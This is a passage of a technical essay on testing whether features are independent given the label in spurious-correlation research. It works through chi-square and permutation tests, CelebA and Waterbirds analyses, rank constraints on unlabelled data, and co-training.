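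The penalty checks a weaker condition, that the within-class covariance of g and h averages to zero across the classes. It would miss the dependence in the example with outputs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. It can also miss dependence when a positive covariance in one class cancels a negative one in another.

On Colored MNIST, ACTIR reached 70.3% in the test environment and 85.3% after seeing ten labelled examples from it. On the PACS pictures, it beat standard training by 1 to 3 points when the new style was art, cartoons or photographs, but on sketches it scored 62.1% against standard training's 65.4%. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training styles were too similar, since all of them have colour, unlike the sketches. On tumour images from a new hospital, ACTIR raised accuracy from 70.8% to 77.7%, a smaller gain than the one mentioned earlier from lowering the learning rate and shortening the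 training.

They also designed the artificial dataset with a direct arrow between the features so that their own method, ACTIR, would fail. Stable Feature Boosting later succeeded on this dataset. ACTIR scored 43.5%, rising to 64.2% with ten labelled examples, while invariant risk minimisation scored 69.6%.

The missing independence, which Jiang and Veitch blame, cannot fully explain the failure. All of the method's requirements are met when g is built on the stable feature and h on the XOR of the two features, as in the re-coding described earlier, so the right solution was available but training did not find it. One possible reason is that the two training environments were more alike than in the artificial dataset where the method worked. The spurious factor agreed with the label in 5% and 20% of examples, compared with 95% and 70% in the artificial dataset, so there was less evidence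 that its relation to the label is unstable.

### Is it enough to know the type of relation?

All these methods require knowing the causal graph, which is rarely known for a real dataset. Editing the examples can avoid this problem. Wang and Veitch prove that a model trained to give the same output for every edited version of an input becomes the best counterfactually invariant predictor, whichever of their graphs is true. The edits must cover every value of the spurious factors and change nothing else.

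Such edits are hard to make for many kinds of data without assuming a graph. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a system for editing X-rays and acknowledges that images and labels alone cannot rule out hidden common causes. If such causes exist, an edited X-ray may differ from the one the patient would have had.

Kaur and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that choosing a constraint requires knowing only the type of relation between the attribute and the label, which people often know from how the data were collected. This is convincing for Waterbirds, whose makers pasted each bird onto a background chosen according to its class. Data from several environments can sometimes also reveal the type, but Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that this generally fails when the invariant features vary between environments.

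But the type is enough only if the rest of their graph is right. In one of their examples, a medical dataset, patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill. They classify posture as linked to the disease by a common cause, so under their graph the output should be independent of posture overall. But a disease changes how the lungs look, and if the label causes the features, the output should instead be independent of posture within each class.

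Among patients with the disease, those lying down are probably more seriously ill, and their lungs probably look worse. Posture and lung appearance are then dependent both overall and within the class, so penalizing either dependence would push the model away from signs of severe disease. The direction of the arrow between features and label therefore matters more than the type of relation. If the label causes the features, the type doesn't change the constraint, but one still has to check whether anything besides the label links the attribute to the invariant features.

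## How far the assumption can be checked on real datasets

When both features have been annotated, a standard statistical test is enough to check the assumption. If the label has a few possible values, X_inv ⟂ X_sp | Y means that the two features are independent within each class.

### Testing one class at a time

A fresh sample of 400 cow pictures might include 100 that show a hump and 280 that show grass. Each number in brackets is the count we would expect if hump and background were independent, which is the row total times the column total, divided by 400.

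| Cows | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Hump visible | 62 (70) | 38 (30) |
| No hump visible | 218 (210) | 82 (90) |

The chi-square statistic measures how far the two sets of counts are apart:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 4.06

We compare this value with a chi-square distribution. A table with r rows and s columns has (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom, which is one here. If the features were independent, 4.4% of samples would give a value at least this large, so the p-value is 0.044.

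Suppose 400 camel pictures give χ² = 0.57, with a p-value of 0.45. The assumption covers both classes, so we need to test them together. We can add the two statistics and their degrees of freedom, which gives 4.63 with two degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.10. Or we can reject the assumption if either class has a p-value below 0.05 / 2 = 0.025. Neither method rejects it here. The second is usually better at finding a dependence that exists in only one class, like the one created by the annotator who made two separate checks.

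The chi-square distribution is a poor approximation when some expected counts are very small. A permutation test avoids this approximation by shuffling the backgrounds among the cow pictures a few thousand times, recomputing the statistic each time, and counting how often it is at least as large as the original. Shuffling breaks any link between hump and background but leaves the number of humps and the number of grassy pictures unchanged. The test also works with other measures of dependence, such as the distance correlation described earlier, so the features need not be categorical.

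### Why a discrete label helps

None of this works if the label is continuous, such as a severity score with many decimals, because no two examples then share a label. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that any test of conditional independence for continuous variables that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the independent distribution, also detects every dependent distribution at most 5% of the time. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

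The proof relies on the fact that a mixture of many conditionally independent distributions can be arbitrarily close to any dependent one. A test that rarely rejects the distributions being mixed also rarely rejects the mixture, or the dependent distribution close to it. For example, two features might both depend on the later decimals of the severity score. In a finite sample where each score occurs once, this can look just like a direct link between the features.

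*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) examines a weaker requirement, under which the false alarm rate only has to approach 5% as the sample grows. Every such test still detects some dependent distributions barely more than 5% of the time, even in very large samples. But the paper also constructs a test that detects every dependent distribution more than 5% of the time and almost always detects a dependence above a chosen strength once the sample is large enough.

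Extra assumptions also help. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists smoothness as one of them, which means that a feature's distribution changes only gradually with the conditioning variable. Patients with nearly equal severity scores can then be grouped together. If a group covers too wide a range of scores, severity still varies within it and makes the features dependent, as breed does within the class "cow".

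With a discrete label, a permutation test always controls the false alarm rate. But Shah and Peters note that even for ordinary independence, no test is uniformly good at detecting every dependence. The condition most easily confused with the assumption, Y ⟂ X_sp | X_inv, is harder to test because it conditions on the shape, and two animals hardly ever have exactly the same outline.

### What a result reveals about the graph

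Under faithfulness, a test on all the data and another within classes together narrow down the possible graphs. The table assumes two classes.

| Features overall | Features within classes | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Independent | Label is the middle of a chain or a common cause |
| Independent | Dependent | Label is a common effect, possibly through a hidden cause |
| Dependent | Dependent | Direct arrow, subclasses, pooled environments, label errors, selection, or a common effect combined with another link |
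| Independent | Independent | At least one feature is unrelated to the label |

The first row cannot distinguish a chain from a common cause, because the two graphs are Markov equivalent. The third row covers most of the ways the assumption can fail, and the test does not show which one is responsible. Identifying it requires further annotations, such as breed or country. If the dependence disappears within each breed, subclasses explain it, and if it disappears within each country, pooling data across countries explains it.

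In the second row, only the overall independence is informative. If both features are related to the label, the two-class formula given earlier shows that overall independence already implies dependence within at least one class.

Failing to find a dependence is weak evidence of independence when the class has few examples. For two yes-or-no features, the correlation within a class is φ = √(χ² / n), which is 0.10 for the 400 cows. A test at the 5% level needs about 800 pictures to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size, and about 80,000 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01.

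The opposite problem arises in large datasets, where a negligible dependence can have a tiny p-value. It is therefore better to report the size of the dependence with its uncertainty. For a weak dependence, χ² / (2n ln 2) approximates the mutual information within the class in bits. For the cows this is 0.007 bits, about the same as 1% wrong labels produced in the earlier example.

### Two assumed graphs for CelebA

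In *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2023) used chi-square tests to check whether CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, fits the causal graphs that other researchers had proposed for some of its annotations. Those researchers were using the graphs as ground truth to evaluate methods for learning causal relations.

In the first graph, age and gender do not affect each other, and both affect whether a person is bald and whether the person has a beard. Age and gender should therefore be independent overall but dependent given baldness or beard. The p-values for age and gender were:

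| Age and gender | Original images | Curated images |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
| Given baldness | 0.0019 | 0.0 |
| Given beard | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Given both | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The first row contradicts the graph because age and gender are not independent in the original images. Zhu and colleagues concluded that everything else matched. They then created the curated version by pairing each randomly drawn image with an image of a person of the same age group and opposite gender.

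The p-value in the first row does not show how serious the mismatch is, because it also depends on the number of images tested. CelebA has 202,599 images. If the test used all of them, a p-value of 0.00001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01, or 0.00007 bits of mutual information. Age and gender would then be close enough to independent for most purposes, and no curation would be needed. If the test used only 1,000 images, the same p-value would correspond to a correlation of 0.14.

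The next two rows give little support to the graph. In the original images, age and gender were already dependent before conditioning on baldness, so their dependence afterwards is not evidence of a common effect. A better test would be whether conditioning changes the strength or direction of the relation. In the curated images, age and gender are independent only because of the pairing. Both are also related to baldness, so by the two-class formula they must be dependent among bald people, among everyone else, or both, whatever the direction of the arrows.

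The last row doesn't fit the graph, which implies that age and gender are still dependent given both baldness and beard. Neither version of the data shows this dependence. The tests have one degree of freedom, which suggests that each used a single group, probably people who are both bald and bearded. Nearly all of them must be men, so gender hardly varies and the test has little chance of detecting a dependence.

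The graph implies one independence of the same form as X_inv ⟂ X_sp | Y, between baldness and beard given their common causes, age and gender. A test of this would have been the most relevant result here, but Zhu and colleagues give no p-value for it. The curation could not have affected the result, because choosing images by age and gender does not change the relation between baldness and beard within each combination of age and gender.

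The second graph, which concerns smiling, makes gender a cause of whether a person's eyes are open and implies that gender is independent of smiling and of having an open mouth. The data contradict both independences, with p-values of 0.00003 and practically zero. Gender and open eyes, which the graph connects directly, have the weakest relation of all, with a p-value of 0.02. On the full dataset that would be a correlation of 0.005. The paper gives the significance threshold as 0.01 in one place and 0.05 in another, and the relation is significant only at 0.05. Zhu and colleagues advise against using this version because they find it ethically troubling to assume that gender causes people's eyes to be open.

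### A graph estimated from the annotations

One can also estimate a graph from the data instead of testing an assumed one. *Causality–Δ* (Rezvan, Gille and colleagues, 2026) does this with CelebA's 40 yes-or-no annotations. In the estimated graph, heavy makeup appears as a possible common cause of a pointy nose and rosy cheeks. The two attributes have a correlation of 0.40 across the dataset. If makeup is their only link, they should be uncorrelated among people with heavy makeup and among people without it.

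Rezvan and colleagues tested this indirectly. They trained a model that turns random noise into faces, changed the noise slightly, and used a classifier to measure which attributes changed together. Across 10,000 generated faces, changes in the scores for pointy nose and rosy cheeks had a correlation of 0.16. Among the roughly 1,700 faces whose makeup score barely changed, the correlation was 0.04.

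With 1,700 faces, 0.04 is within sampling error of zero, so the result fits the estimated graph. But selecting faces whose makeup score is insensitive to small changes is not the same as selecting faces without makeup, because a face with obviously heavy makeup could also have a stable score. Rezvan and colleagues acknowledge that the drop does not prove a common cause, that they chose the cutoff by rule of thumb, and that they did not try the method on a common effect, where conditioning should increase the correlation.

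They also suspect that more samples would bring the 0.16 closer to 0.40. This seems unlikely, because the sampling error with 10,000 faces is only about 0.01. The gap probably comes from the generative model, from the classifier, or from comparing changes in attributes with the attributes themselves. Calculating the correlation between the two annotations separately for people with and without heavy makeup would be a direct test that needs neither model.

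### Waterbirds, where the graph is known

For Waterbirds, the best evidence is the procedure that generated it. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset as follows:

1. They took photographs of birds with known species and labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird".
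2. They cut each bird out of its photograph.
3. They pasted it onto a picture of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class got the matching background. In the validation and test sets, half did.

The graph is the chain species → label → background, which implies the assumption if chance alone decides which waterbirds are placed on land. Sagawa and colleagues published their script and note that rerunning it produces a different dataset because of the random seed, which is consistent with random placement.

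Anyone can check this on the finished data, because the copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, lists each picture's species, label and background. A table of species against background for waterbirds alone can be used to test whether the two are independent within that class. A permutation test suits this data particularly well, because shuffling the backgrounds within a class repeats what the script did.

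The independence applies only to the type of background. The amount of visible water can still depend on the size of the bird.

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) models datasets of this kind with the same chain. It puts the noise between core feature and label in Waterbirds at 0% and the noise between label and background at 5%. With no noise in the first step, the bird's appearance determines the label, so Waterbirds is one of the rare datasets in which the assumption and full informativeness can both hold exactly.

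Nobody assigned attributes this way in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, reversing the roles in the experiment by Barsbey and colleagues. The training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387 show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues note that they could balance the test set only for Waterbirds, because they could not produce more examples of the rare groups in the other datasets. For the same reason, we cannot use a script to check whether the hair of blond men looks like the hair of blond women.

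### Why group sizes cannot test the assumption

Research on spurious correlations usually describes a dataset by its groups, one for each combination of label and attribute. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for CelebA and Waterbirds, and so does *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026). The group sizes determine P(x_sp | y), but the assumption concerns P(x_sp | x_inv, y), and estimating that requires a third annotation, for x_inv.

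The group sizes in the Waterbirds training set don't show whether the assumption holds. The set has 56 waterbirds on land. The assumption would hold if these were a random selection of waterbirds and fail if they were all mallards, but the four group sizes would be the same in both cases.

The distinction also affects how we interpret a benchmark. Yi and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on examples sampled to balance the classes, and a second one with a penalty on differences in average loss between groups of the same class. The accuracies within one class of each dataset were:

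| Group | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| Blond women | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| Blond men | 62.2% | 91.8% |

With ordinary training, the gaps are similar, at 26 points for waterbirds and 29 for blond people. In Waterbirds, the birds on land are on average the same kinds as those on water, so the change of background accounts for the gap. In CelebA, some of the gap could come from the hair itself. If the men labelled blond tend to have darker hair than the women, a classifier given only the hair would also make more mistakes on the men.

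The second column shows that training can nearly equalise the accuracies, but this is a fact about the model and doesn't settle whether the assumption holds. A penalty can achieve this by removing the influence of gender or by compensating for a real difference in hair.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, criticise another summary based on group sizes, the mutual information between label and attribute. It measures only how often the two occur together, and they argue that the difficulty of a benchmark also depends on how easily a model can learn each of them. Their own measure compares a normally trained model with one trained to give every group equal weight:

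K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | normal model)]

K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, and they interpret K as the difficulty due to the spurious correlation. K is a better guide to a model's behaviour than group sizes, but neither tests the assumption. If blond men have darker hair than blond women, giving them more weight would help the model recognise dark blond hair, and K could rise even for a model that cannot detect gender.

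The dispute matters in practice because the best method can differ between benchmarks. Bell and colleagues compared 22 methods, and the best on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied contexts. Nobody has established how much of this difference comes from dependence within classes, which could not be detected from the group sizes.

### Tests on medical data

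*Diagnosing Failures of Fairness Transfer Across Distribution Shift in Real-World Medical Settings* (2022) uses conditional independence tests to identify which parts of the data change when a model moves to a new setting, with one application in dermatology and one in electronic health records. A typical question is whether a skin condition looks the same at two sites, given the diagnosis and the patients' demographics. Schrouff and colleagues found that real changes can be more complex than the literature often assumes, with several parts of the data changing together.

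These tests rightly derive independences from a causal graph and check them on the data. But they test how the environment relates to the other variables. A dataset can pass all of them and still violate X_inv ⟂ X_sp | Y, because stability across environments does not imply that the features are independent given Y.

To test the assumption directly for the chest drains discussed earlier, researchers would have to measure how far each lung has collapsed and compare patients with and without a drain among those labelled "pneumothorax". An expert would first have to check the labels without using the drain as a clue, because label errors can mask the effect of treatment.

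### Features that nobody annotated

When nobody has annotated a feature such as an animal's shape, the usual substitute is the output of an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. The result of a test on these numbers depends on the encoder as well as the data.

Suppose hump and background are independent among cows, but the encoder sometimes misclassifies a sand dune as a hump. In the earlier sample, where 70% of cows are on grass, it wrongly detects a hump in 10% of the humpless cows on sand. Then 64% of the cows with a detected hump are on grass, compared with 72% of the others. With 4,000 pictures in the same proportions, the p-value for the test of independence is about one in a million, even though the assumption is true.

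Encoders can also hide a real dependence. A network trained to classify animals may discard differences between cows that do not help predict the label. If its output is nearly the same for all cows, the test is close to the case where independence holds trivially because the invariant feature does not vary within a class. If training included a penalty for dependence, as in Stable Feature Boosting, passing the test may show only that the penalty worked. The network might have re-coded the features to make them independent, which is useful for prediction but is not evidence that the original features were independent.

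Independent measurement errors have a more predictable effect, which is to weaken the correlation between features. If two yes-or-no features are each present in half of a class, and each measurement is wrong 10% of the time, independently of everything else, their correlation shrinks by a factor of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Independent features stay independent, but a weak dependence becomes easier to miss. If blurred pictures cause errors in both measurements, however, the shared errors can make independent features look dependent.

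A proxy that is good enough for training may not be good enough for testing whether features are independent given the label. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, plus four irrelevant attributes. Its accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the true attribute and 37.8% for standard training, so lipstick was a good substitute for gender in training. But within the class "blond", lipstick could be correlated with the look of the hair because of styling and makeup, even if gender were not.

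One remedy is to cut the animal out of each picture, give the cut-out to one network and the background to another, and train the pair to distinguish real combinations from combinations shuffled within the class. If the pair does better than chance on new pictures, animal and background are dependent given the label. The hole left in the background has to be covered, for example with a plain rectangle of fixed size, because otherwise the networks could match the hole's outline to the animal.

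On Waterbirds, this test should detect no dependence, because the script had already shuffled the backgrounds. On ordinary photographs it would probably detect dependence every time, since animal and background share the same light and the same camera. That would violate the assumption for the full images, but not necessarily for the features relevant to a classifier. After a failure, it is therefore necessary to check which cues revealed the dependence.

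### Pictures without labels

Independence within classes leaves a trace even in data without labels. Write the joint probabilities of the two features as a table M, with one row for each shape and one column for each background. If there are K classes and the assumption holds, then

M(x_inv, x_sp) = Σ_y P(y) P(x_inv | y) P(x_sp | y)

Each term in the sum is a table whose rows are all multiples of one another, so it has rank 1. A sum of K such tables has rank at most K, so every row is a combination of at most K basic rows. A rank above K rules out the assumption.

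Here are 1,000 unlabelled pictures of cows and camels for which shape and background are independent within each species:

| | Grass | Sand | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hump | 140 | 340 | 20 |
| Horns | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Neither | 80 | 100 | 20 |

The last row is a quarter of the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2, the most that two classes allow. If the last row were 60, 60 and 80, it would not be a combination of the first two, so the rank would be 3 and explaining the table would take at least three groups. The cause might be an unrecorded breed that often stands in snow, but a direct arrow between the features could have the same effect.

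The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A table with two rows and two columns never has a rank above 2, so the condition rules out nothing in a two-class problem with yes-or-no features. The condition is also hard to apply to small samples, because random variation gives almost every observed table the highest possible rank. One has to test whether the excess is larger than chance would produce.

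Even when M has the right rank, it does not uniquely determine the shapes and backgrounds in each class. We can write M = ABᵀ, where A describes the shapes in each class and B the backgrounds, but (AR)(R⁻¹Bᵀ) gives the same table for any invertible K × K matrix R. Requiring all probabilities to be non-negative excludes some of these alternatives, but usually not all.

### What a third feature adds

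A third feature can remove the ambiguity. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) uses this to estimate a model's error on new, unlabeled data. The method requires that the input divides into three parts, called views, that are independent given the label, and that the model's loss splits up correspondingly.

A simplified case shows the principle. Three classifiers each use a different view and output +1 or −1. Each is equally accurate in both classes, and their mistakes are independent given the label. Let aᵢ be twice the accuracy of classifier i, minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. The average product of two outputs is then

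cᵢⱼ = aᵢ aⱼ

and we can observe it without labels, because it depends only on how often the two classifiers agree. Three such equations determine the accuracies up to a sign:

a₁² = c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃

If the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, the products are c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24. The formula gives a₁ = 0.8, which corresponds to the correct accuracy of 90%. It does not determine the sign, because three classifiers that are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with each other just as often. We therefore have to assume that the classifiers are better than guessing.

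The estimate depends on the independence assumption. If the first two classifiers share some of their mistakes and c₁₂ rises to 0.60, the first classifier's estimated accuracy rises to 95%, although its true accuracy is still 90%. The fit doesn't reveal this error, because three unknowns can fit these three equations exactly.

With a fourth classifier, there are six equations for four unknowns, and the assumption becomes testable. Independence now requires

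c₁₂ c₃₄ = c₁₃ c₂₄ = c₁₄ c₂₃

If the fourth classifier is 75% accurate, each product is 0.096. The shared mistakes would raise the first product to 0.12 and leave the others unchanged, so the test would detect them. These equations are an example of the rank constraints described earlier, so passing the test does not rule out a selection process, which can produce the same pattern as a common cause.

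Shape and background are only two views. A third might be an animal's call or a caption, but it would have to be independent of the other two given the label, and a caption that mentions the grass would not be. Stable Feature Boosting needs only two views because it learns the relation between shape and label from labelled training environments, which replaces the third view.

### Lessons from co-training

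Researchers have worked with the same assumption since the 1990s in co-training, a method for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) used the method to recognise the home pages of university courses. It took two views of each page, the page's own text and the text of links pointing to it. Each view had its own classifier, which labelled the pages it was most confident about. Those pages then became training examples for both classifiers.

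The analysis of co-training assumes that each view alone determines the label and that the views are independent given the label. Independence lets each classifier average out the other's mistakes, just as it lets Stable Feature Boosting learn from imperfect pseudo-labels. Starting from 12 labelled pages, co-training reduced the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%.

This success is not evidence that the views were independent. Some dependence within the class seems likely, because a page's text and the links to it can both reflect the subject of the course.

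Du, Ling and Zhou (2011) tried to verify both assumptions in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?* Their checks were quite effective with a large labelled dataset but unreliable with a small one. They call this unfortunate, because people use co-training when they have few labels. They also tried splitting a single set of features into two suitable views, which was also unreliable with few labels.

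We can test the assumption in the training environments, which have labels, but a method that uses spurious features in a new environment needs the assumption to hold there too, where we have no labels. A new country may have unfamiliar breeds with their own habitats, which would make shape and background dependent among its cows. Checking the rank condition might reveal this without labels if the features take enough values. Otherwise, someone has to label a sample of pictures from the new country, and a test on a small sample can miss a weak dependence.
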